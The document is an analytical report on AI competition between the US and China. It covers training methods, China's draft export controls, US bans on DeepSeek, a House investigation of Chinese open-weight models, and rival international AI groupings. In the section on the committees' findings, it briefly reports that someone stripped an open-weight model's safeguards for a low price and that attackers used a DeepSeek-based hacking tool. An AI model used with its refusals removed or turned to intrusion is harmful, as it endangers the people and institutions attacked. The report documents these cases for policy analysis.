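Western developers take training methods from Chinese papers as well as building products on Chinese weights. A good example is group relative policy optimisation, which DeepSeek published in 2024 and used to train R1. The model writes several answers to the same question, a program scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely:

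advantage = (score − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose a model answers a mathematics problem eight times and gets it right twice. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. The usual earlier method needed a second model, often as large as the first, to estimate how well an answer should score. DeepSeek's method uses the average score of the eight answers instead, which saves a lot of memory. Nvidia and the Allen Institute for AI have both trained American open models with versions of it.

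Ideas also travel in both directions. The American researcher Keller Jordan published a training algorithm called Muon in 2024. Moonshot adapted it for much larger models, published the changes and used them to train Kimi K2. American labs could then read how to train larger models with Muon.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reveal little about how they train their best models, so outsiders can't tell how much they use Chinese methods. Their secrecy also makes the exchange uneven, because American labs can read Chinese papers freely while Chinese labs have to learn about the best American models largely from the models' answers. If Chinese labs kept more of their flagships closed and published less about them, Western labs would lose access to models and research that US export controls don't protect.

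| Tie | Direction | Latest measure | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips sold to China | US to China | US licenses H200 sales, and Beijing limits purchases | Weak, with reversals on both sides |
| Nvidia chips rented abroad | US to China | Licence needed above about 760 H100s per data centre since November 2026 | Weakening fast |
| Distillation of closed models | US to China | Data taken from Claude down 90 to 99 percent | Weakening at Anthropic and OpenAI, partly moving to Google and Meta |
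| Joint papers | Both ways | 2.7 percent of NeurIPS papers in 2025 | Number steady, share slightly down |
| Researchers | Mostly China to US | 87 of 100 still at US institutions in 2025 | Earlier arrivals stay, but more researchers remain in China |
| US open models and papers | US to China | Llama in 106 NeurIPS papers from Chinese institutions in 2025 | Still strong, though Llama is losing ground to Qwen |
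| Chinese open models and papers | China to West | Qwen in 63 NeurIPS papers from US organisations in 2025 | Strengthening |

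## How are Beijing and Washington restricting the movement of models?

China has started to control which AI technology its companies may transfer abroad, while the United States has focused on where Chinese models may be used domestically. Neither government has banned published weights outright. China's draft rules exempt them, and the American bans adopted so far apply to government systems, not to private companies.

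### From the July talks to the October draft

In July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other technology companies about possibly limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a later Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, adds that Anthropic's Mythos had worried Beijing by showing how much AI could help hackers. Moonshot still published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July. Officials may have been considering limits only on closed models, or may have wanted the companies' views before deciding anything.

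In October the Chinese government proposed actual rules, using its catalogue of technologies that are banned or restricted for export. Companies may not export banned technologies, and they need a licence to export restricted ones. China's commerce ministry explained in July 2025 that companies can export anything else freely as long as they register the contract. The catalogue dates from 2001 and covers software as well as factory equipment. In 2020 the government added a type of recommendation algorithm, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok to an American buyer.

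On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's export controls, banning the export of 14 and restricting 26. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. The public had until 15 November to comment.

China's draft export rules would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, core government work or key information infrastructure. Companies would need a licence to export designs for certain advanced AI chips. The draft also covers programs that generate malicious code and tools that search for software vulnerabilities, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*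 (2026).

Zhao Qiuyan, an industry researcher quoted by the Global Times, describes the two levels as a ban on "core" large models and restrictions on "important" ones. The effect of the rules will depend largely on how officials apply these terms. It isn't clear whether a general-purpose closed model such as Alibaba's Qwen4-Max is core, important or neither.

China's commerce ministry says it wants to prevent the loss of control and improper spread of technology, and denies targeting any country, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, gave a more commercial reason, telling the Global Times that the catalogue helps stop other countries from "cherry-picking" advanced Chinese technology while they hold back China's research.

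### What would count as an export

Suppose a bank in Malaysia wants to use a Chinese model. Whether the draft affects the bank depends on how it gets the model.

| How the bank gets the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, app, website or online software service | Not controlled |
| As a small version that runs on a phone or similar device | Not controlled |
| By downloading weights that are already public | Not controlled |
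| From a Chinese company's own cloud servers abroad | Simplified procedures possible, such as an automatic licence |
| As a private installation on the bank's own servers | Licence needed if it transfers restricted technology |

The ministry exempts technology that has already entered the public domain through open release or academic papers. It also lists "exports involving open-source AI technologies" among those that could qualify for simplified treatment. Summaries that describe open-source technology as either exempt or automatically licensed are therefore each partly right. Under an automatic licence, an exporter normally still has to apply, but officials approve the application without weighing its merits.

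The exemption clearly covers GLM-5.2, which anyone can already download. It can't cover a new model's weights before their first release, because they are not yet public. That release therefore seems to belong in the automatic-licence group, unless the model contains banned technology. But the ministry says in its explanation only that such exports "could" qualify, so officials would keep some power over new releases.

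The draft most heavily restricts closed models that run on foreign customers' own servers. If the Malaysian bank refuses to send its data to a Chinese API, it could still download an open-weight model without waiting for a Chinese licence. The rules could therefore give labs another reason to publish their weights, if automatic licences are granted automatically in practice.

Moonshot's agreements with cloud companies are harder to classify. Kimi K3's weights are public and should be exempt, but a cloud company may also need unpublished software or engineering help from Moonshot to run such a large model well. Providing either could count as a transfer of technology.

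### Export registration and the final catalogue

Export registration began on 16 October, before the catalogue was final. Before transferring any technology listed in the draft, a company must register the export in the commerce ministry's online system. This applies when a company sells the technology to a foreign owner, licenses it for use abroad, or lets a foreign organisation gain control of it. Companies must also register transfers that were already under way.

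Registration gives the government information before it has decided what to ban. A lab may have to complete both export registration and service registration for the same model. Labs might also be unsure whether they have to register an open-weight release, since its licence lets people abroad use the weights. The exemption for public technology covers models that are already public, but it leaves unclear whether labs have to register new ones.

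The draft was probably not yet final in early December, since the ministries took much longer to finalize earlier revisions. China Daily's *China solicits public opinion on adjustment of tech export ban catalog* (2025) covered a draft issued on 2 January 2025. The final version came out on 15 July with the same number of additions, changes and deletions as the draft. The revision before that took about a year, from late 2022 to December 2023. According to Han Kun, the ministries narrowed or clarified some of that earlier revision's new entries on advanced technology after hearing from industry. AI companies may be able to persuade them to narrow some of the new restrictions too.

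### DeepSeek in government agencies

On 20 October 2026, four days after China published its draft, the US government published an order to remove DeepSeek's products from civilian agencies' computer systems. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that the order is dated 24 July, so it was probably not written in retaliation for the draft, though officials may have timed its publication as a response.

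Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued the order under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The law created a council of federal agencies that reviews evidence about risky suppliers and can recommend excluding them. Under the order, agencies must stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates and remove their products, though they can request exceptions.

The order also covers other companies' products if they were developed using DeepSeek's technology, presumably including Deep Cogito's American model, which started as DeepSeek-V3. It does not affect Qwen, Kimi or GLM. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) reports that businesses and individuals can go on using DeepSeek.

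The Department of Homeland Security has banned DeepSeek from civilian federal agencies' IT systems, except their national security systems. The House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026) describes the ban slightly too broadly, as covering all of these agencies' IT systems. Congress had already ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI in the defence policy act for 2026.

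Several states acted much earlier. Texas banned DeepSeek from government devices in January 2025, and New York and Virginia followed in February. Much of the early concern was about the chatbot. In April 2025 the House Select Committee called DeepSeek's website and app a "direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering", according to the news site CyberScoop. That argument doesn't apply when an agency runs a copy of the weights on its own servers, because the copy doesn't have to send anything to DeepSeek. The federal order also covers products that others build with DeepSeek's technology, so worries about data collection can't fully explain it.

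### Advisories, bills and the Entity List

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory on distillation. They called the Chinese tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*). The advisory is a warning and does not restrict anyone. It also concerns the copying of American models rather than the safety of using Chinese ones, and a company that distilled an American model could still publish a model that is safe for a business to use.

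Some bills would go much further than the DeepSeek order. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban imports of AI technology developed in China, which could make it illegal to download Qwen. The No Adversarial AI Act, introduced that June, would have the supply-chain council list AI from China and other adversaries, and would bar agencies from using it, with some exceptions. The House committees were still recommending a general federal ban in November 2026, so Congress had evidently not passed one by then. Bills that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

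Officials and lawmakers have also debated adding more Chinese labs to the Entity List. A listing restricts exports of American technology to a lab, which can make its next model more expensive to train, but it doesn't stop Americans from using the lab's current model. CAISI, which belongs to the same department that runs the list, could legally download GLM-5.2 even though Z.ai was on the list. Treasury sanctions could go further by prohibiting most business with a lab, including the hosting agreements that Moonshot now requires.

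### The House committees' investigation

The most detailed official case for restrictions came on 20 November 2026 from two Republican committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino of the House Homeland Security Committee and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China. They had begun their investigation in April with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes Cursor. In July they added the food delivery company DoorDash, and the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026) announced that the inquiry was continuing.

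According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the committees investigated how companies choose and acquire Chinese models, and whether the United States offers a good enough alternative. All three companies supplied documents and briefed the committees' staff. The committees also received classified briefings, held private discussions with agencies, academics and industry, and consulted American AI developers, some of which compete with the Chinese labs. Outsiders can't check all of the evidence because part of it is in a classified annex.

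The table sets out the committees' five findings, using the details in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

| Finding | Main evidence | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese open-weight models are widely used in the US and hard to track | Three companies' records, and a 41 percent share of downloads | How common they are in the wider economy |
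| Cost, customisation and performance drive adoption, and the US lacks a competitive alternative | Companies' explanations, and a ranking in which the best American open-weight model came tenth | Whether most businesses need a higher-ranked model |
| Much of China's apparent progress comes from American models | The September advisory, and reported sales of training data worth $500 million a year | How good the Chinese models would be otherwise |
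| Beijing uses open weights to create dependence | State policy, investment and subsidies | Whether this is why the labs publish |
| The risks are growing | Tests of hacking ability, code quality and the removal of safeguards | Whether American companies' use has caused any harm |

The strongest evidence comes from companies. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so none of this use would have appeared in spending figures.

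The cases of Airbnb, Cursor and DoorDash don't show how much use of Chinese AI is hidden, because there was already public evidence about each company. Airbnb's chief executive had praised Qwen in 2025, and a user had exposed Cursor's reliance on Kimi. The committees' letter to DoorDash cited a social media post by one of the company's founders, according to Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026). The committees describe the cases as "illustrative, not exhaustive". Estimating hidden use would require a random sample of companies, including some that had never mentioned Chinese AI.

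There is less evidence of dependence. News reports widely repeated DoorDash's statement that it could take up to six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system. But Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) also reports that DoorDash could replace Chinese models in most of its other uses almost immediately. The committees accept that running the models on American servers greatly reduces the risk of user data going directly to China.

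### What the committees infer about Beijing and the labs

The House Homeland Security Committee argues that Beijing is deliberately pursuing foreign dependence. It quotes a State Council instruction to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy who described the approach as combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". This is good evidence that some people in the Chinese system see foreign dependence as an aim of the policy. It doesn't show that Moonshot or Z.ai published weights for that purpose, and both had strong commercial reasons to publish. A policy of spreading models as widely as possible would also be hard to reconcile with the July talks about restricting foreign access to the best ones.

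CNAS argues that widespread use of Chinese models gives the Party leverage "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". That could be true of updates, technical support and future models. The argument is less convincing for a model that a company has already downloaded, since nobody in China can switch it off.

The committees also found a July tender for a Chinese army cyber training facility that required DeepSeek, and another military project that called for models from four Chinese developers on an offline network. Large American companies, including Airbnb, also use some of these model families. The tenders are evidence that the army finds the models useful, but they do not show that it can influence the copies those companies run.

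The finding on American technology is partly right. US labs have good evidence that Chinese developers collected their models' answers on a large scale, but Chinese labs have also made important advances of their own, including designs that a lab can't obtain by copying Claude's answers. In written testimony to the Select Committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan described DeepSeek Sparse Attention, a method that reduces the computing and memory needed to process text. Z.ai later adopted it. Moonshot has developed a different design that can handle up to a million tokens at once.

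The committees' warnings about misuse are better supported. The committees report that someone reduced the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest open-weight model from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent for an estimated $4,400. They also cite public reports that an attacker broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in the autumn with a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. A ban on DeepSeek in American agencies would not have prevented this attack, because it would not have applied to the attacker. Attackers can misuse American open-weight models in the same way once those models are good enough.

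### Recommendations and replies

The committees made 12 recommendations. They want Washington to support American open-weight models, test Chinese ones systematically and share more information about threats. They would bar Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, with a narrow waiver process for government use. They also recommend penalising developers that illicitly distil American models and scrutinising American companies that sell training data to Chinese labs.

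The disclosure plan combines a provenance standard, which would set out how to record where a model came from, with an "AI bill of materials", which would list the models inside a product. Under such a system, Anysphere would have had to tell its customers at launch that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5. Anyone could still use the product, but a bank or defence contractor could take the model's origin into account when deciding whether to do so.

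*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that none of the three companies immediately answered a request for comment. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, supported the committees. He argued that companies will always neglect security to save money up front, and that China knows this.

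In August, before the investigation ended, experts quoted by China's state-run Global Times called the letter to DoorDash politically driven and warned that such actions would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The warning about costs is partly supported by the committees' own finding that price was a main reason for choosing Chinese models, but it does not address their security concerns.

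### Why published weights are hard to recall

A data centre with a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can copy Kimi K3's 2.8-terabyte file in about 40 minutes. If a government announced a ban starting the following week, anyone who wanted a copy would have plenty of time to make one. Users can then run the model without any contact with its developer, and changing the licence for the next model does not revoke the permission granted with this one.

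Governments could order repositories to remove a model, but no single government controls them all. If Washington forced Hugging Face to delete Qwen, Alibaba could still offer it on ModelScope. If Beijing forced Alibaba to withdraw it, the copies on American servers would remain, as would Qwen's derivatives, many of them under other names.

Finding these derivatives is partly a technical problem. Investigators can identify an exact copy by its hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, but changing a single parameter changes the hash. They can still compare a modified model's weights with the original's, because the two often remain very similar after further training. However, a company selling a closed model will not normally provide its weights. Comparing weights also doesn't work for a distilled model, which may share no parameters with the original.

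The United States had a similar problem with encryption in the 1990s. It required licences to export strong encryption software, but PGP, a free program for encrypting email, had already spread abroad over the internet. Washington had relaxed most of these controls by 2000. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the most advanced closed-weight American models. The rule exempted models with published weights, and China's draft makes much the same exception. The Trump administration abandoned the US rule in May 2025.

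The committees compare Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment, which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace. They are right that an altered model is harder to find than a radio on a tower. But replacing a model does not usually require new hardware or a technician's visit, and DoorDash's answers suggest that it is often quick. A network operator also needs spare parts and software updates from its supplier, whereas a company can run an old copy of Qwen indefinitely.

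### Measures that can still work

Hosting rules would be most effective against the largest models. Few companies can run Kimi K3 themselves, so a ban on hosting it would affect most of its American users. The government could enforce the ban against a fairly small number of cloud companies. Hosting rules would do little to restrict a Qwen model that fits on a laptop, and small models make up most downloads. American companies could also avoid the rules by renting servers abroad, unless the rules covered their use of foreign hosts.

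Procurement rules only require the government to control what it buys, so it doesn't have to find every copy of a model. It can require a contractor to state which models its product contains, and can cancel the contract or sue if the statement is false. The contractor must then ask its own suppliers which models their products contain. The proposed bill of materials would help most here, because a company selling to the government may not know that a tool it uses was built on DeepSeek. Such rules can also affect private buyers, because a software company may not want to maintain one version for the government and another for everyone else.

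Beijing has the most power over models that labs have not yet published. It can delay a release, require a licence or tell a lab to offer a model only through an API. Companies abroad could keep their existing copies, but these would fall behind as new models appeared. An old model may be good enough to summarise support calls for years, but a company selling a coding assistant would notice the difference within months.

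Officials may have little time to use this power. Kimi K3's developer, for example, released the weights 11 days after launching the model. Longer delays would give regulators more time to examine a model while its developer can still withdraw it.

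## Do other countries have to choose a side?

Most governments can still run a Chinese open-weight model on American chips, and several do. But Washington and Beijing have each set up an international grouping for AI, and American officials have drafted a letter telling partners that they can't belong to both. Kazakhstan is the only country known to have signed up to both. So far the groupings require little of their members. American control over chip exports puts much more pressure on governments to choose.

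### Pax Silica and WAICO

Pax Silica is an American-led group of governments that cooperate on the supply chain for AI, from minerals and electricity to chips and data centres. Seven countries signed its declaration in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel (ITIF, *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*, 2026). Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) soon followed, and the European Commission signed for the EU on 25 June 2026 (European Commission, 2026). ITIF, a Washington think tank, counted 25 signatories in August.

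The declaration, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) published with the *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit*, is about 500 words long. Signatories "encourage" partnerships, "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to technology, and "intend" to strengthen their cooperation on security. The text does not mention China, although its passages on overcapacity and dumping plainly refer to Chinese industry. The most practical passage is about working together to enforce each country's own rules on sensitive technology, which would include export controls. When Singapore signed, its digital ministry, MDDI (2025), called the declaration non-binding, and the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* notes that it adds no new policy on semiconductors.

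The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is more formal, at least on paper. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding treaty in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), and 38 had signed by mid-August. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists the first 37 signatories, which include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but no EU country.

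Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, examined the WAICO treaty article by article. The table compares the treaty's terms with those of Pax Silica.

| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Non-binding declaration | Treaty, which takes effect after three ratifications |
| Purpose | Secure supply chains for AI | Wider access to AI, training, and coordination of rules and standards |
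| Decisions | No governing body | A council decides by consensus or, failing that, by two-thirds of those voting |
| Money | No common budget | Annual contributions from members, and outside money if the council approves |
| Leaving | No procedure | At least one year's notice |

WAICO members' clearest obligation is to pay an annual contribution. The council will set each country's share using the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, and may take into account a country's ability to pay. The organisation may deal only with civilian AI. Its tasks include matching countries that need AI with countries that can supply it, and encouraging members to build an open-source ecosystem together. Any state can apply to join, and the treaty sets no conditions.

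Magliveras suggests that WAICO could one day issue binding rules, but that looks distant. According to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026), China became the first signatory to approve the treaty only in November, so two more had to ratify it before the organisation could legally begin. Technical standards seem a more likely source of influence, because many members have little AI industry of their own and may adopt the standards of whoever equips and trains them. SESEC also raises this possibility.

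### American packages and the AI Opportunity Statement

In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create a programme for exporting complete packages of American AI. Groups of companies propose the packages and name the countries they hope to sell to. Each package must combine chips and servers, data systems, models, security measures, and applications for a use such as health care or farming. The government can provide loans, guarantees and diplomatic help for the proposals it selects.

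A health ministry with few engineers might well prefer the package to buying each part separately. It would also have less reason to consider Qwen, because the package includes an American model. The programme combines layers that a buyer could otherwise buy from different countries, although a customer with its own engineers could still run Qwen on the same servers. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presents American technology as a route to national sovereignty in AI and rejects global governance of AI.

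The AI Opportunity Statement (officially the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*) followed in June 2026, with 35 signatories. Some countries, including Bahrain, signed it without joining Pax Silica. The signatories favour "pro-innovation" regulation and investment in data centres, and plan to "explore opportunities to jointly export our AI stack". They endorse both open and closed models as long as these are "trusted", a term the statement does not define. The statement does not commit them to avoiding Chinese models or staying out of other organisations.

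### The draft letter

On 14 August 2026, Reuters' *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to all 35 signatories of the statement, and that countries that also signed up for Beijing's framework would lose their place in the American coalition. The department tells governments to "choose deliberately" and warns that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing," according to the draft quoted in IntelliNews' *Washington may force Kazakhstan to choose between competing US, China AI alliances*.

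Reuters had seen the draft and talked to one US official. That is good evidence that the State Department was considering the warning, but weaker evidence of a settled policy, since the draft was undated and officials could still change it. Newspapers in many countries carried the story, but they were repeating Reuters. Caixin Global, a Chinese business publication, said in September that Singapore had received the letter, but Alekeyev (2026), in *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda*, wrote on 9 November that the State Department had still not sent it.

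Few governments would have to do anything if the draft condition took effect. According to Reuters, it concerns membership of a rival grouping, not purchases of Chinese technology. Singapore, the UAE and the EU have not signed WAICO, so they could accept the condition and keep using Qwen. Even Kazakhstan could easily avoid a conflict by not ratifying the treaty.

Kazakhstan has made no public comment and continues to work with both sides. IntelliNews' *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026) reports resistance to US pressure there and in Uzbekistan, which has signed WAICO but also wants more American technology. According to *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026), China submitted a paper to a UN meeting in July saying that all countries have the right to choose their own path in digital technology.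 This principle suits China because its most widely used models are free to download and it has few advanced chips to withhold.

### Singapore

AI Singapore, a government-funded programme, develops a family of models called SEA-LION for the languages of Southeast Asia. It trained the first version from scratch and built later ones on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. In November 2025 it released a version based on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which it had trained further on more than 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text.

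AI Singapore built SEA-LION because most large models were trained on little Burmese, Khmer or Lao. It probably chose Qwen more for its general ability and permissive licence than for its language coverage, since it could add the missing languages itself. Takase and Honda estimate that Gemma 3's training data contained a much larger share of languages other than English and Chinese than Qwen 3's, and AI Singapore had released a Gemma version only three months before the Qwen one.

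Singapore's government helped found Pax Silica a few weeks after AI Singapore released the Qwen version. Caixin Global reports that the Trump administration assured Singapore in May 2026 that membership did not require it to choose between the United States and China. Under the American rule of 19 November, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore despite its membership, just as they do for Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, which signed WAICO.

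### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE has come closest to choosing a side. Its leading AI company, G42, used Huawei equipment and owned shares in Chinese technology companies until American officials objected. G42 sold the shares and began removing the equipment, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company. A year later Trump announced plans for an enormous data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would use American chips. G42 gave up Huawei to get chips and investment, before the Pax Silica declaration existed.

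In February 2026 G42 offered the Americans further assurance by proposing a system that would continuously verify where American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). Other Pax Silica members could copy the system.

The choice applied only to hardware, however. In September 2025 G42 and an Abu Dhabi university, MBZUAI, launched K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B and run on chips from the American company Cerebras. Two months later the Commerce Department approved the sale to G42 of the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. American officials either did not mind that G42 was building on Chinese weights or did not think it was reason enough to block the deal. The next K2 Think, released in January 2026, used a base model developed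 in the UAE.

In 2023 G42 and the university trained an earlier model, Jais, from scratch on Arabic and English because the models then available were poor at Arabic. K2 Think was designed for mathematics, science and programming, so Arabic had little to do with the choice of Qwen.

### The Czech Republic

In July 2025 the Czech government banned DeepSeek's products from the state administration. The national cybersecurity agency, NÚKIB, had warned that the company protected user data poorly and that Chinese law could force it to cooperate with the state. The warning covers DeepSeek's app, website and API, but exempts its open models if they run locally, have no contact with the company's servers and can be fully inspected.

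The American order against DeepSeek is broader, since it also covers products that other companies build with DeepSeek's technology. Italy's privacy regulator focused on personal data when it blocked the DeepSeek chatbot in January 2025. European officials were mainly trying to control where their citizens' data went.

Language played no visible part in these decisions, but it has more influence on what Europeans build. Charles University in Prague coordinates OpenEuroLLM, a project to train open models in all the EU's official languages. These models would give public agencies another alternative to DeepSeek.

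### Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington on 25 June 2026 and the WAICO treaty in Shanghai three weeks later. The country has minerals that chipmakers need but makes no advanced chips. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* describes what the country gets from each side.

Both of Kazakhstan's national supercomputers use Nvidia's H200 chips, and the first started late because the country had to wait for an American export licence. The government also plans a $10 billion site with 100,000 processors in Ekibastuz with Firebird, an American developer that works with Nvidia. The country's AI models draw on both American and Chinese work. Developers built two prominent Kazakh-language models, KazLLM and Sherkala, on Meta's published weights, while Kazakhstan launched its national model, AlemLLM,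 in partnership with the Chinese lab 01.AI. Schoolteachers have licences for OpenAI's services.

ISSAI (2025), the Kazakh institute that developed KazLLM, argues that systems such as ChatGPT perform substantially worse in Kazakh than in English, and that their makers have not adapted them to local culture. A Chinese model might not have solved the problem, since Chinese and Western models both did badly on Kazakh in Wang and colleagues' language-identification test. Poor coverage of Kazakh was therefore a reason to train a model on local text, whichever country supplied the starting weights.

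Kazakhstan trains foreign models further, so it depends on foreign labs for its next base model, although nobody can take away the weights it already has. Switzerland avoided that dependence by training its own model, Apertus, though it still used Nvidia chips. Its public universities trained Apertus from scratch on text in more than 1,000 languages, released it in September 2025, and published the training code and details of the data.

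### Where could a break hold?

Caixin Global argues that countries should ask which layers of AI could stay divided, not only whether AI will split in two. It argues that a lasting split depends on whether one actor can control a layer. Governments can count chips and stop them at the border, and only a few companies make the most advanced chips or the machines that produce them. But once a lab publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them, and distillation spreads the model's abilities further. Caixin therefore expects the hardware industry to split in two while models continue to cross borders. It calls this the worst of both, because everyone pays for duplicate infrastructure and neither side gets the security it wanted.

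The four countries support much of this argument. The UAE gave up Chinese hardware to get American chips and then built on Qwen, and Kazakhstan uses American chips with models from both sides. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would install thousands of Huawei's Ascend chips and run DeepSeek on them. The Commerce Department had warned a few days earlier that using these chips, even abroad, could violate US export rules. The minister's office withdrew the announcement within a day.

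But Caixin's prediction of two hardware industries has not yet come true outside China. The countries described here mostly depend on American chips, and Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers have few to export because they can't meet demand at home. For now, a government that loses access to Nvidia has no equally good supplier. If Huawei or Alibaba could export large numbers of competitive chips, an American threat to withhold Nvidia's would lose much of its force, but the hardware division would also become more complete.

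Caixin is also too quick to treat all models alike. Its claim that distillation leaves almost no trace is true of a finished model but not of the requests used to make it, a great many of which Anthropic has detected and blocked. Closed models are about as easy to withhold as chips, as the American order to Anthropic in June 2026 showed. The Czech measures show that a government can also block DeepSeek's service fairly effectively, even though it can't recall DeepSeek's weights. The layer that resists a break therefore consists only of published weights that someone can run on their own hardware.

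Caixin uses Singapore as its main example of a country that can't choose, arguing that banning Chinese models would hollow out its economy. SEA-LION does not support such a strong claim, since AI Singapore has already built on three foreign model families and could presumably go back to Gemma with some retraining and perhaps some loss of quality. Private companies in Singapore may have built more around Chinese models, but Caixin doesn't estimate how much.

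### Could mixing suppliers become impossible?

The American official who talked to Reuters took a harder line, which 박 (2026) summarises as saying that a country can't present itself as a trusted partner in the American technology ecosystem while taking part in a competing Chinese project. If Washington applied this principle to using Chinese products as well as joining Chinese projects, a country that wanted Nvidia chips would have to give up Qwen.

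Pax Silica has no power to impose such a condition, but the United States could attach it to export licences. The rule of November 2026 already restricts renting advanced chips to Chinese companies. The planned site at Ekibastuz could therefore run Kimi for Kazakh hospitals, but it would need a licence to rent thousands of processors to Moonshot. A stricter rule could also cover the models. G42's proposed monitoring system would check whether a chip's use was authorised, and a similar system might be able to report which model was running.

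Mixing Chinese and American technology could also become impractical without any new prohibition. If Chinese labs' models came to run well only on Huawei's chips, buyers would have to take both or neither, though CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 showed no sign of this. American export packages could also make mixing impractical if governments bought whole systems and stopped hiring people who could replace individual parts.

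The UAE's experience is the best evidence against the official's view. When the United States approved the chip sales to G42, it could have required the company to stop using Chinese weights, but the sales went ahead without that condition. A ban on Chinese models would also hurt American chip sellers, because some customers would buy fewer chips if they could not choose which models to run on them.

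Such a condition, like a ban on hosting, would be much easier to enforce for the largest models than for small ones. Countries that mainly need translation, tutoring or customer service in their own languages can usually manage with smaller models, so they have less to fear from it than countries that hope to offer the largest Chinese models as a national service.

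## How much can a reader of English learn about Chinese AI?

Someone who reads only English can learn a great deal about how Chinese models work and about the national leadership's official positions. Much less is available in English on local rules, arguments inside companies, and how officials apply rules. Machine translation has made Chinese documents far easier to read, but a reader still has to find them, open them and work out which ones matter.

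### What appears in English

Chinese labs write most of their technical reports in English, since they want foreign developers to use their models. DeepSeek had published more than ten papers before R1, according to Institutional Investor's *Why DeepSeek’s Models Blindsided U.S. Tech Illuminati and Market Whizzes*. State media also translate leaders' important speeches quickly. Xinhua published an English text of Xi Jinping's address to the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, the day of the speech.

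| Material | What English readers usually get |
|---|---|
| Labs' technical reports | Full text |
| Leaders' public speeches | Official translation |
| Main national laws and standards | Translations by universities and law firms |
| Draft rules | News summaries, with the full text in Chinese |
| Local rules and lists of registered AI services | Little or nothing |
| Company interviews and expert debate | Whatever a newsletter chooses to translate |

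Summaries can mislead, as when accounts of the October 2026 export draft conflicted over open-source technology. Sometimes Chinese readers also get only a summary. When the Politburo, the Party's top leadership group, held a study session on AI in April 2025, state media published a summary, which CSET translated as *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo*.

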